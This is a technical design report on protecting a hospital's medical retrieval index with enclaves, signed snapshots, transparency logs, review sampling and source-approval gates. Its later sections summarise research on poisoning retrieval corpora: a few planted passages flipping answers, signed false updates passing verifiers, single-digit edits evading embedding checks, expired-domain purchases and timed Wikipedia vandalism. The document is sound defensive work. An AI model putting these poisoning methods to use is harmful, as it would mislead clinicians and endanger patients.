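Software can't set the register back, so after 30 days of hourly updates its value depends on 720 roots and their order. The verifier needs the whole list to recompute that value. With the 48-byte hashes of Intel's TDX, the list is about 35 kB, which is manageable. The verifier treats the last entry as the current root, and must trust the measured program to extend the register before switching to a new snapshot.

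With the third method, the enclave creates a signing key pair at start-up and includes the hash of the public key in the hardware report. For each new snapshot, the enclave signs the root, the version number and the verifier's nonce. The enclave doesn't need to restart or request another hardware report, and the verifier has no history to replay. The measured program must also report the root correctly, but the verifier already relies on that program to run the search. If the private key leaks, anyone who has it can sign false statements until verifiers stop accepting it, so the hospital should replace the key pair and its hardware report regularly, perhaps once a day.

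The signed statement suits hourly updates best, and a register is a workable second choice. The launch measurement suits an index that changes a few times a year.

### Rollback and freezing

A verifier that has saved a floor of 4813 will reject version 4790, even if its signatures are genuine. A verifier connecting for the first time has no saved floor, so it relies on the status statement, which is at most 15 minutes old.

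The enclave has a similar weakness after a restart. It reads its snapshot from a disk that the operator controls, so the operator could supply last week's copy, which also has valid signatures. One remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can raise but never lower. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the usual method. The enclave raises the counter when it saves its state, stores the new value with that state, and compares the two after a restart. If the machine crashes after raising the counter but before saving the state, the two values will differ, just as they would if the operator had supplied an old copy.

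The hospital can avoid this false alarm by saving the snapshot before raising the counter. After a crash, the enclave may find a snapshot one version ahead of the counter, but the approvers' signatures show that it is genuine.

Counters are slow, but the hospital needs only one increment an hour, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured 13 a second on a platform's built-in counter. Wear matters more than speed. *CRISP* (2024) describes the counters in SGX as impractical because of their speed and usage limits, and those in Trusted Platform Modules, a common type of security chip, as short-lived. It uses a much longer-lasting counter in flash memory.

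A hardware counter also belongs to one machine, so moving the service to another server requires a trusted party to transfer the count. Replicated services remove this dependence. As *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains, ROTE keeps counters in a group of enclaves and needs a majority of them for each read or write. Nimble uses a majority of enclaves to maintain hash chains and lets the operator replace enclaves in the group, which a long-running service needs.

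Nimble's main drawback is its handling of frequent writes. *Rollbaccine* (2025), which describes a competing system, reports that Nimble normally groups its writes, leaving short periods in which a rollback goes unnoticed. With grouping turned off, Nimble was 208 times slower than Rollbaccine in a test of file-system writes. The hospital would write one entry an hour, so it would have no reason to group entries.

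If every client's verifier follows the acceptance rule, the counter is a second line of defence. It is more useful when some clients check only the enclave's code, because the enclave itself can then refuse to serve an old snapshot.

An operator can also freeze the service by ignoring updates and serving the version it already has. The saved floor doesn't help if the verifier never receives a newer one, but the status statement expires. If the hospital raises the floor at 9:00 to withdraw its faulty snapshot, a verifier following the rule will reject that snapshot by 9:15. This works only if someone other than the operator holds the status key. Otherwise the operator could keep signing status statements with the old floor.

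*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular re-signings by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework, because they address "a pretty narrow threat model". They also add a way for the service to fail, since verifiers reject a good index if the status signer is offline for more than 15 minutes. The hospital could extend the lifetime to an hour, but a withdrawn dosing table could then remain in use for up to an hour. For a medical index where urgent withdrawals are expected, the short lifetime is worth the trouble if the hospital runs a spare signer.

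### Mixed versions during a changeover

While the hospital introduces version 4813, some replicas still serve 4812, and a clinician who asks the same question twice may get one answer from each version. Forcing all replicas to switch at the same time would cause more outages than it prevents. The hospital can instead leave the floor at 4812 until the last replica has switched, then raise it to 4813.

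Each replica loads the new snapshot alongside the old one. It finishes open questions with the old snapshot and uses the new one for new questions. During the overlap, it needs memory for both snapshots, including 8 GiB for the two sets of embeddings. The service should search only one version for each answer and include the version number in its signed response. A later question in the same conversation can use the newer version.

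Under the acceptance rule, a verifier saves the floor instead of the highest version it has seen, so that it keeps working during this changeover. If it rejected any version lower than the highest it had seen, it would refuse every replica still on 4812 after one answer from 4813.

Replicas also need to download complete snapshots. If the hospital overwrites files during a download, a replica may receive parts of two snapshots and reject the result because the root doesn't match. The Update Framework prevents this by putting version numbers or hashes in file names, so a client can finish reading one version while the server writes the next.

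The combined root prevents an operator from pairing Tuesday's texts with Monday's embeddings, but a service with separate indexes for drugs and guidelines could still combine approved versions that were never current together. The framework addresses this with a signed file, confusingly called the "snapshot" file, that lists the current versions of its other metadata files. The hospital could do the same by putting the roots of both indexes in one manifest.

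### Equivocation and transparency logs

Suppose someone steals two approver keys and signs two different manifests, both numbered 4813. The clinics receive one and the auditor the other. Both manifests have valid signatures, are unexpired and meet the floor, so neither party can detect the fraud from its own copy alone.

A transparency log gives both parties the same public history to refer to. The log hashes each new manifest into the next leaf of a Merkle tree and signs the tree's root. It then issues a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that the verifier can check without contacting the log. Ten years of hourly manifests would make 87,600 leaves, so an inclusion proof would contain at most 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order.

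Certificate Transparency uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which extends this approach to signed statements about any product. They note that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest signing but makes the signer accountable for it.

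A receipt alone doesn't prove that version 4813 is unique, because the thief could register both manifests and get a receipt for each. Either someone has to read the log and notice the duplicate, or the log has to reject a second manifest with the same index name and version. SCITT permits the second option, since a log can set its own registration policy and that policy can depend on existing entries. The log then needs the index name and version number in readable form, even if the hospital registers only a hash of the rest of the manifest.

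The log's operator could also show one tree to the clinics and another to the auditor. To catch this, the clinics and the auditor have to compare the signed tree roots they received and ask the operator for consistency proofs between those roots. The operator can't provide a valid proof if the trees have conflicting histories. The hospital can make this fraud harder by registering each manifest in two independently run logs and having verifiers require both receipts.

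Registration also takes time. SCITT lets a log return a receipt some time after it accepts a statement, so if a log took an hour, every snapshot would be an hour older when released. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), an individual draft that expired in August 2026, proposes registering the Merkle roots of AI decision records daily at its middle assurance level and hourly at its highest. For an hourly index, the hospital would need a receipt for each version before releasing it, preferably within a few minutes.

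The standards are partly finished. In November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the architecture as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard published that June. The programming interface was in the publication queue, and the steering group was evaluating a receipt format for CCF, a ledger framework that runs in enclaves. The page also listed 39 related documents, many of them about recording what AI agents do, but none mentioned retrieval indexes in its title. The hospital could use the general format but would have to define its own manifest fields and duplicate rule.

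### What a human reviewer can catch

Signatures and logs show who approved a snapshot, but the approval is weak evidence about its contents if the approver didn't read them. Reading all the hospital's 1,000 daily changes at one minute each would take nearly 17 hours, so approvers may prefer to read a random sample.

If h of N changed chunks are harmful and the reviewer reads n at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful chunk is

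P = 1 − C(N − h, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 harmful chunks among 1,000, a sample of 100 gives P ≈ 41%. Reaching 95% takes 450 chunks, or seven and a half hours of reading.

These figures are for finding at least one harmful chunk. A sample of 450 has less than a 2% chance of containing all five, so sampling is useful only if finding one bad chunk makes the approver hold back every change until someone has read them all. If an attacker needs only one harmful chunk, such as a single altered dose, the reviewer would have to read 950 of the 1,000 changes for a 95% chance of seeing it.

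The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful chunk they read. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance of catching at least one of the five falls from 41% to 23% with a sample of 100, and from 95% to 72% with a sample of 450. A reviewer may easily miss a plausible but wrong dose without the original guideline to compare it with. Reading the text, however large the sample, would not reveal the altered embeddings that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied.

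Random sampling is as likely to pick a visitor-parking notice as a dosing table. If 60 of the day's changes concern doses, the pharmacist can read all 60 in an hour and sample the rest. This does more for patient safety than reading 60 changes chosen at random, as long as an attacker can't hide a dose in a chunk the software has labelled as harmless.

Review also makes the index older. If the hospital freezes a new snapshot every T hours and each review takes D hours, the newest information in service is between D and D + T hours old, and D + T/2 on average. With daily snapshots and a 450-chunk sample, T = 24 and D = 7.5, so the age ranges from 7.5 to 31.5 hours and averages 19.5.

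Smaller batches shorten the delay without increasing the total reading. If the 1,000 changes arrive evenly through the day, each hour brings about 42, and one person can read them in 42 minutes. The newest information is then between 42 minutes and 1 hour 42 minutes old. But the hospital then needs a reviewer on duty day and night, and changes rarely arrive evenly. A new edition of one large guideline could bring several hundred changed chunks in an hour.

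A hospital without round-the-clock reviewers has to accept an older index, read less, or approve some documents based on who supplied them, which the next section examines. Whichever it chooses, it needs a faster route for urgent withdrawals than for ordinary additions.

### Withdrawing a snapshot or one document

Nobody can take back a signature, so verifiers need newer information that overrides it. The log doesn't provide this automatically, because the receipt for a withdrawn manifest remains valid. The SCITT architecture (Birkholz et al.) recommends that a signer who learns of a change in a product's quality register a new statement under the same signer and subject names. The hospital should do this to keep a public record of the withdrawal, but verifiers stop accepting the snapshot because of the status statement.

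If only one dosing table is faulty, the hospital can withdraw it as follows:

1. Tell the enclave to block the table immediately, using a signed list of withdrawn chunks that the measured program checks before it fills a prompt.
2. Build version 4814 with a deletion record in place of each of the table's chunks.
3. Have two approvers confirm that nothing else in the corpus changed, then sign and log the new manifest.
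4. Switch the replicas and raise the floor to 4814.

The block list protects the service quickly while the new snapshot is being prepared, but it needs its own version number and expiry. Otherwise the operator could withhold the latest list. If the hospital can't trust the operator to deliver the list, it can raise the floor to 4814 at once and leave the service unavailable until the new snapshot is ready.

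In step 3, the approvers can use software to compare the old and new leaves and read only the differences, instead of rereading the corpus. But a deletion can cause harm too, for example by removing a warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, so someone should check what the table contained. The hospital also has to search for copies and paraphrases, because neither the block list nor the deletion record will catch them.

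Clinicians may already have acted on the old table. If the service attaches a version number to every answer and the clinics keep those numbers, the hospital can warn everyone who received answers from the affected versions. The hospital can't identify those people from a log of manifests alone, because the log doesn't record who asked what.

If a new snapshot is faulty, the hospital can restore the previous one by signing its root again in a new manifest with a higher version number. Verifiers will accept this manifest without lowering their version floor, and the log will show that the return was deliberate.

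### Erasing text when its old root remains

Legal erasure requires more than withdrawal. If the corpus includes a case report about an identifiable patient who has the right to have it deleted, the hospital has to remove the report from the current index, stored snapshots and backups. It also has to delete its embedding, which can reveal part of the text. But the log is append-only, so it will keep every root that covered the report.

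A root is 32 bytes and doesn't contain the report, but someone could still check a guess at the report's text against old hashes. The hospital prevents this by destroying the report's salt along with its text. It can keep the leaf hash so that inclusion proofs for other chunks in the old snapshot still work. After the deletion, nobody can rebuild the old root from the original documents, and a later audit of that snapshot has to use the stored leaf hash without recomputing it from the text.

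This requirement affects how the hospital makes its salts. If it computes them all from one secret key, it can't destroy a single salt without destroying the key to all of them. It could instead store a separate 16-byte salt for each of the 2^20 chunks, which takes only 16 MiB per snapshot. It could also use a different key for each snapshot and destroy that key when it no longer needs to prove anything about that version.

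Encryption can help with backups. Yamakawa's draft requires "crypto-shredding" at its highest level. The operator encrypts content before storing it and later destroys the key, making every remaining copy unreadable. To erase one report this way, the hospital needs a separate key for that report. The hospital cannot erase copies that clinics have already received.

The draft also provides for legal holds, which suspend deletion when records must be preserved for litigation or an investigation. A patient might request erasure of a report while a court requires the hospital to keep it as evidence of what the service told a clinician. The hospital can withdraw the report from retrieval immediately and, if the law allows, keep a sealed copy until the hold ends.

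Legally, a leftover hash may still count as personal data, depending partly on whether anyone can link it to a person. The hospital can reduce the risk by keeping personal details out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues warn those who register statements to check them for such details, and note that a log can store hashes instead of full statements. A manifest with a harmless root could still expose the patient if it gave the reason for an update as "removed case report on" followed by the patient's name. Even a log that holds only hashes reveals when the hospital changed its index, and an extra version between two hourly updates may show that the hospital withdrew something in a hurry.

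## Approving document sources instead of contents

Suppose most of the hospital's 1,000 daily changes come from about 50 suppliers, such as medicines agencies, specialist societies and the hospital's own departments. Under source approval, the approvers decide which suppliers to trust, and a program called the ingestion gate admits those suppliers' documents without anyone reading them. This takes far less work than reading every change and keeps the index more up to date, but it can also let in a supplier's mistakes and documents planted by someone who breaks into the supplier's systems.

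### The admission rule

The gate applies one rule to every document:

admit(doc) = filters(doc) and (signed(doc) or fetched(doc))

The condition signed(doc) requires that an approved supplier's key signed the document's hash, number, version and date. The approved list must also allow that supplier to write on the document's subject, so that, for example, a car-park contractor can't supply dosing tables. The version must be higher than any the gate has already admitted under that document number. Otherwise the operator could submit a superseded guideline whose signature is still genuine.

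Many suppliers publish documents on their websites without signing them. For these suppliers, fetched(doc) holds if the gate itself downloaded the document from an address on the list and followed no redirect to an address off the list. The gate must have used an encrypted connection and checked its certificate. The domain must have the same owner as when the hospital approved it, and the text must have stayed unchanged for a waiting period.

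Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, grades suppliers instead of only accepting or refusing them. The design is for government services, and its trust values τ run from 1.0 for official law down to 0.1 for unsigned documents. The search multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its supplier's trust:

score = similarity × τ^α

With α = 1, a public comment (τ = 0.3) with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27 and ranks below an agency publication (τ = 0.8) with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.48. For legal and medical questions, the design also sets a minimum trust of 0.8. Weighting keeps doubtful documents available for questions that no better document answers. But it makes approval depend on the search program as well as the snapshot, so an outside verifier can check a yes-or-no rule more easily.

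### One document passes through the gate

Suppose the medicines agency publishes version 4 of a guideline on blood thinners. The gate handles it in five steps:

1. It hashes the file and checks the agency's signature over the hash and the other signed fields.
2. It removes invisible characters and hidden layers of text, then hashes what remains.
3. It cuts the cleaned text into 40 chunks and writes a signed provenance record for each.
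4. It runs the filters and sets aside any chunk that fails.
5. It computes an embedding for each remaining chunk, adds the chunk to the index and puts its text, embedding and provenance record in a leaf of the Merkle tree.

Step 2 matters because a language model may read text that a person looking at the page can't see. RAGShield blocks a document if cleaning removes more than 20% of it and flags it if cleaning removes more than 5%. In Patil's design, the supplier's signature covers the cleaned text, so the supplier and the gate have to clean the document in exactly the same way. The hospital can avoid this requirement by checking the signature on the original file and keeping the hashes of both the original file and the cleaned text.

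*RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) describes a suitable record for step 3. It contains the chunk's identifier, hash and source address, the supplier's name, the filters' verdicts, the time and the signer's identity. Each record is 575 bytes and takes about 56 microseconds to sign, so the records for the hospital's whole corpus would occupy roughly 600 MB and take about one minute to sign. If someone moves a genuine record to a different chunk, the signature still verifies, and only recomputing the chunk's hash reveals the swap. If the text and the record are in the same leaf, the snapshot root also commits to their pairing.

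The agency signed a whole file, so a clinic that receives only one chunk can't check the signature. The clinic has to trust the gate's statement that the chunk came from that file.

### Running the gate in an enclave

If the hospital runs the gate on an ordinary server, its records are only the operator's word. In attested ingestion, the gate runs inside an enclave that signs what it did. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains the mechanism for programs that check AI agents. An enclave runs a known program f on a public input x and a secret input s, which gives the output r = f(x, s). The hardware then signs a report containing the program's measurement and the commitment

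d = Hash(x, r)

The hospital's gate fits this scheme if

- x is the source list, the filter version, the embedding model and the previous snapshot root,
- s is the batch of new documents, and
- r is the new snapshot root.

The verifier checks that the measurement matches the gate program it has approved. It then recomputes d and checks that x names the approved list, filters and model. It does not need any of the documents. These checks replace the two approvers' signatures on every manifest, while the expiry times, version floors and public log stay the same. The approvers now sign the source list, and sign again only when it changes.

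The previous root is part of x because otherwise the operator could prepare its own snapshot, have the gate add one legitimate document to it, and present the result as the gate's work. Each report therefore links to an earlier one. The gate must either build the first snapshot from an empty index or start from a root that people approved in the older way.

Attested ingestion also prevents the mismatch between texts and signed embeddings that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied. They discuss VectorPin, which signs each embedding together with its text and the model that produced it, but detects only changes made after signing. The measured gate computes every embedding from text it has just admitted, so the operator cannot choose one, and an auditor does not have to reproduce the embeddings bit for bit on other hardware.

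徐, 塚田 and colleagues (2025) apply enclaves to the whole life of a RAG database in a poster from the Japanese company NTT, *TEEを活用した安全な RAGデータベース作成・管理方式* (roughly, "a secure way to create and manage RAG databases using enclaves"). In their scenario, an outside vendor's application searches a company's confidential data while contractors tune the database. Tuning includes changing the embedding model, rebuilding the index and reloading data, any of which can change the answers. Access controls determine who may do these things but don't record what that person did.

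The NTT design therefore puts four components in the enclave. A registration program loads documents once a manager has approved them, and a tuning program accepts only permitted operations through a fixed interface. The database logs the time, target, operator and signature of every operation, and a fourth module turns the log into an attestation report for an outside auditor. The poster leaves a prototype and measurements of the overhead to future work, so the hospital can't use it to estimate the overhead of such a system. Its treatment of tuning is still useful, because a strict approval process achieves little if a contractor can rebuild the index without going through it.

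Commercial services offer much less. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none provides cryptographic provenance for its retrieval corpora. Their products return source addresses or citations, but the model writes the citations, which are not securely tied to the stored documents.

An enclave cannot verify that the agency's dose is right. Wang and Wu (2026) make this limit explicit in *PAGR*, which presents a mathematical framework for retrieval. They prove that their system derives only true statements if its sources are correct and its rules are sound, and they note that ingesting a source does not establish that it is correct.

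### How few documents an attacker needs

Approving only the source of documents is risky because published attacks can change an answer with very few false documents. Kapelinski and Kreutz report that PoisonedRAG added five malicious texts per target question to collections of millions, and the models gave the attacker's answer to about 90% of the questions. They then gave a different model, with 3 billion parameters, the top five passages from poisoned search results for each of 100 questions. It gave the attacker's answer to 98 of them. Patil's overview lists a 2025 attack, AuthChain, that works with a single document.

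Patil argues that signature checks limit the damage in proportion to how much of the corpus carries a signature. If p is that share, then for an attacker without an approved key

success with the check ≤ (1 − p) × success without it

By this formula, signing 99% of documents would cut an attack's success rate from 90% to at most 0.9%. The formula holds when every document is signed (p = 1), but for smaller shares it assumes that an attack weakens as the unsigned part shrinks. PoisonedRAG's results suggest that an attack needn't weaken this way. One per cent of the hospital's corpus is about 10,500 chunks, enough to hold five false chunks on each of 2,000 questions. A gate that keeps accepting a few unsigned documents for convenience therefore loses most of its value against outsiders.

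Checking the publisher's signature offers little protection if the supplier is compromised. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) put 150 false passages into a corpus of 950 and signed the update with the publisher's valid key. Both of their verifiers accepted it, including one that checked version, expiry, revoked keys and the embedding model. They then asked a 3-billion-parameter model 30 questions it had answered correctly before the update. It answered none correctly, giving the planted answer to 14 and declining to answer 15.

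Checks made at question time hardly helped. A filter that rejected poor matches let the false passages through because they matched the questions unusually well. Two further checks, on whether the retrieved text supported the answer, stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, since the false passages did support them. The false passages made up a far larger share of the corpus than a real attacker would probably manage, and the researchers say a curator might have noticed how formulaic they were. Neither detail changes their conclusion that someone has to establish trust in the content before signing it.

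### What RAGShield's 0% covers

RAGShield adds content checks to the signatures, and its main reported result is that no attack succeeded. Patil tested it on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions and 63 attack documents from five kinds of adversary, then tested a sixth kind that overwrote 20 existing documents. The figures give the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded.

| Adversary | No defence | Signatures only | Full RAGShield |
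|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden text in a file | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who edits documents in place | – | – | 17.5 |

The paper's abstract mentions six kinds of adversary and claims a 0% success rate across all of them, but that figure covers only the first five. The sixth succeeds by editing documents already in the index, which RAGShield treats as part of the trusted background, so it never checks the edited versions. Its content checks run only on new documents and compare each one's embedding with those already in the index. A document is suspicious if it covers the same topic as an authoritative one without closely matching it, if too few others resemble it, or if it lies far from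 the centre of its topic. These checks would probably have missed the edits anyway, because each edit changed a single number, such as 1788 to 1789, and the old and new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.9964.

The hospital's snapshots already expose such an edit, because changing one digit changes the leaf and the root. The hospital still needs a rule about who may make the change. In the update packages that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe, one key is enough to add a chunk, but changing an existing chunk requires signatures from several editors. An insider with a key that can add chunks could still add a document that contradicts the old one.

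The "signatures only" column is the part of the test relevant to source approval. Signatures alone stopped every adversary who lacked an approved key but made no difference against insiders. The content checks alone also reached 0% for all five adversaries, so the test can't show that signatures added anything to the full system.

The 0% results can't be assumed to hold in a hospital. The corpus was about 2,000 times smaller, and a result of 0 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%, even for attacks like these. The attacks were also weak, succeeding on only 8% to 13% of questions with no defence, against about 90% for PoisonedRAG. Patil simulated the signatures with a simpler shared-key code. Attack success and false alarms both stayed at 0% across wide ranges of detection thresholds. Patil reads this as robustness, but the test may have been too easy. The content checks also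 need a clean starting corpus. When 10% of it was already poisoned, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time.

A later version of the paper weakens the original result further. Patil reports there that the first version's method, detection by embeddings alone, missed 81.6% of 430 attacks that altered a number or a year in real tax documents. The new method extracts figures and compares them across sources, and it blocked all 430. It detected 69.1% of attacks by people who knew how it worked, and every miss involved a figure that the software failed to recognise. Comparing figures seems better for dosing tables, where one wrong digit can cause harm, as long as most of the sources are honest.

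### Removing a compromised supplier's documents

When the hospital learns that a supplier has been compromised, it has to find everything that supplier sent. RAGtrap keeps two lookup tables for this, one from a chunk's hash to its provenance record and one from a supplier to all its chunks. In an in-memory corpus of 4.36 million chunks, Kapelinski and Kreutz located and deleted 100 chunks in 43 microseconds, compared with 208 milliseconds for a full scan. Either would be fast enough for the hospital, because it then has to build and release a new snapshot.

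Precision matters more. The researchers made 206 documents, each with three poisoned chunks. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 chunks, of which 672 (52%) were clean. Deleting by supplier removed only the 618 poisoned chunks.

The separation was perfect because the researchers assigned all the poisoned passages to one supplier and all the clean ones to others. If a thief broke into the medicines agency and took its signing key, there would be a few false documents among thousands of good ones under the agency's name, and revoking the agency would remove guidance that clinicians need. If the agency knows when the thief got the key, the hospital can remove just the documents that arrived afterwards. It should use the arrival times in the gate's record, because a thief can put any date on a signature.

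Tracing a suspicious passage to its supplier requires the exact bytes. RAGtrap traced 99% of poisoned passages when the investigator had the stored text. The other 1% had also arrived, word for word, from a clean supplier, so it identified neither supplier. When the researchers altered half of the passages, as might happen with text copied from an old answer, the share traced fell to 50%. The hospital can avoid this problem by logging the identifiers of the chunks behind each answer. For documents it indexed before it kept provenance records, it can use slower methods that use a language model to assess which passages caused a bad answer. One of these, RAGOrigin, found essentially all the poisoned passages in the same test and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones.

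RAGtrap relies on the operator to hold the signing key and write honest records. Running its gate in an enclave would remove much of that reliance.

### When an approved address changes

Unlike a signature, which identifies the holder of a key, a web address leads to whoever controls it at the time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that consist of image addresses for others to download. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. One was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

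To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They served only error messages, and they found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack before. They also obtained valid certificates for the domains, so a gate that checked only the address and the certificate would have accepted text from the new owner. Its enclave would then have signed a truthful report of the download.

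An attacker can also exploit an address that hasn't changed hands. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a fixed schedule, and the copying software visits them in a known order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about half an hour. They estimated that a vandal could get false text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles before editors reverted it. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and the estimates don't account for the account bans and rate limits that would slow a real vandal. A gate that fetches its approved pages at five past every hour would be even easier to predict.

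After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets published hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. In 2026, Kapelinski and Kreutz listed both attacks as threats to a RAG corpus collected from the web.

Hashes work less well for an index than for a fixed dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Even a harmless change in format could break the match. The hospital also often fetches a page again because it has changed. If someone has to approve the hash of each new version, the hospital is again approving contents instead of sources.

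The waiting period deals with short-lived vandalism. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. During the wait, the gate should accept corrections only from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could delete good text. Waiting doesn't help against the buyer of an expired domain, who can leave false text in place for months, so the admission rule also checks ownership, and the hospital should ask important suppliers to sign their documents.

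### Documents that never arrive

An operator can also mislead clinicians by leaving out documents, even if every document in the index is genuine. Suppose the agency warns that a common antibiotic makes a blood thinner dangerous, and the operator never passes the warning to the gate. Every chunk in the snapshot still has an approved source and the gate's report is correct, but the snapshot lacks the warning.

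To expose this, each supplier can sign a numbered catalogue of its current documents and their hashes, with an expiry date. The gate must either admit each listed document or record why it refused it. It must also include the catalogue's number in its report, so that a verifier that gets the latest number from the supplier can tell whether the gate used an old catalogue. This requires suppliers to cooperate, and ordinary websites don't publish such catalogues.

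Filters can leave out important documents even when no one intends harm. RAGShield's check for supporting documents assumes that a real policy change appears in several places, so it could reject the first notice of a newly discovered danger, which appears in only one. The hospital should immediately send documents that fail this check to a person instead of discarding them.

### Content, source or both

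This rough comparison assumes that reading a chunk still takes a minute, that vetting each of the hospital's 50 suppliers takes an hour a year, and that 60 of the chunks that change each day concern doses. In the last column, the hospital approves sources and a pharmacist also reads those 60 chunks.

| | Approval by content | Approval by source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per year | About 6,100 hours | About 50 hours | About 415 hours |
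| Delay | Hours | Minutes if signed, a day or more if fetched | The same, plus up to an hour or so for doses |
| Compromised supplier | The reader may notice | Its false documents enter | The reader may notice false doses |
| Missing documents | Reading the changes won't reveal them | Signed catalogues can reveal them | Signed catalogues can reveal them |

The risk from suppliers grows with the length of the list. If each of n suppliers has an independent probability c of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

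P = 1 − (1 − c)^n

If c = 1%, a hypothetical but not excessive rate, P is about 39% with 50 suppliers and under 10% with ten. Limiting each supplier to its own subjects reduces the harm from any one break-in.

For the hospital, combining source approval with human review is worth the extra 365 hours a year. Source approval can handle the parking notices and most routine guidance, while a person reviews doses, warnings and changes to existing documents. The outside verifier can check the source list and the gate program itself, but it has to trust the pharmacist's signature on the chunks that someone read.

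## Running retrieval inside an enclave

After the approvers accept a snapshot, the hospital still has to load it into the running service without letting the machine's operator read or replace it. If the hospital rents its machines from a cloud provider, an enclave can hide the corpus and the clinics' questions from the provider only when every step between question and answer happens inside the enclave.

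### From key release to answer

The hospital encrypts each snapshot before uploading it and keeps the key on a server of its own. The rest goes as follows:

1. The enclave starts and sends the key server a fresh hardware report tied to a new public key.
2. The graphics processor (GPU) signs a report of its own, and the verifier compares its driver and firmware with reference values from NVIDIA.
3. If both reports satisfy the hospital's policy, the key server encrypts the snapshot key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
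4. The enclave downloads the snapshot, decrypts it, computes the root and loads the snapshot only if the root matches an accepted manifest.
5. A clinic checks the enclave's report and sends its question over a connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave embeds the question, runs the search and fills the prompt.
7. The prompt travels encrypted to the GPU, where the model writes the answer, and the enclave encrypts the answer for the clinic.

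*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the application to steps 1 to 3, because a confidential virtual machine doesn't keep out its own administrators. An administrator of Kubernetes, software that many clouds use to manage services, can open a command line inside the machine and read its data. EnclaveX measures the application separately, releases keys only to that application and switches off memory dumps. The hospital could also refuse to approve any image that allows remote login.

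If each snapshot has its own key, the key server can refuse that key to any enclave that restarts after the hospital withdraws the snapshot. An enclave that is already running has the key, so the verifiers still need the version floor.

*EncChain* (Fu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated most of this sequence on Alibaba Cloud. The owner of a knowledge base attests the service, hands over a key and uploads encrypted documents. Software inside an Intel TDX machine decrypts them, computes the embeddings and stores them in a vector database. The developer of the question-answering application handles only encrypted text, and users can search only the knowledge bases whose owners have given them access. EncChain has no equivalent of the root check in step 4, so it protects the documents but does not establish which version it loaded.

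### Where plaintext can leave

| Exit | What an outsider could learn | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside embedding service | Every question and, during indexing, every chunk | Run the embedding model in the enclave |
| Hosted vector database | The embeddings, and usually the texts | Run the search in the enclave |
| Logs and crash dumps | Questions, passages and answers | Encrypt logs for the hospital and disable dumps |
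| Disk accesses | Which parts of the index a question touched | Keep the index in memory or hide the accesses |
| Outside language model | The whole prompt | Run the model on attested hardware |
| GPU memory | The prompt and the model | Use a GPU that encrypts its memory, or a processor enclave |

A hosted database can expose the text it indexes, even though an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2023 that recovered most of a text from its embedding, and concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the corpus. Similarity search also needs unencrypted embeddings, so a database company that encrypts its disks must still decrypt the embeddings to search them, and its own staff may be able to read them at that point.

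The hospital wants to log which chunks went into each answer so that it can trace bad answers to their sources. But a list of chunk identifiers can reveal, for example, that a clinic asked about HIV medication. The enclave can encrypt the logs before writing them to disk, so that only the hospital's key can decrypt them.

The protection a GPU offers depends on the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor but not its own memory, and that the direct links between several H100s are unprotected. The newer B100 fixes both problems. The paper also found that a processor enclave can be cheaper than a confidential H100 for a small model with few simultaneous requests, so a modest medical service might not need a GPU.

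The answer is also meant to carry information out of the enclave, so someone who asks enough questions may still be able to piece together much of a private corpus. Palanisamy and colleagues list this cumulative leakage as an open problem, and hardware isolation doesn't address it.

### Choosing where to keep the index

| | Enclave memory | Encrypted pages on the provider's disk | Separate attested store |
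|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | An index of a few gigabytes | A very large index, or many small ones | Several services that share an index |
| Main cost | Memory | Disk traffic and a more complex search | A second attestation and a network trip |
| Visible to the provider | The timing of requests | Timing and disk accesses | Timing and the size of messages between enclaves |
| Root check | Once, on load | On every read | By the store, which reports the root |

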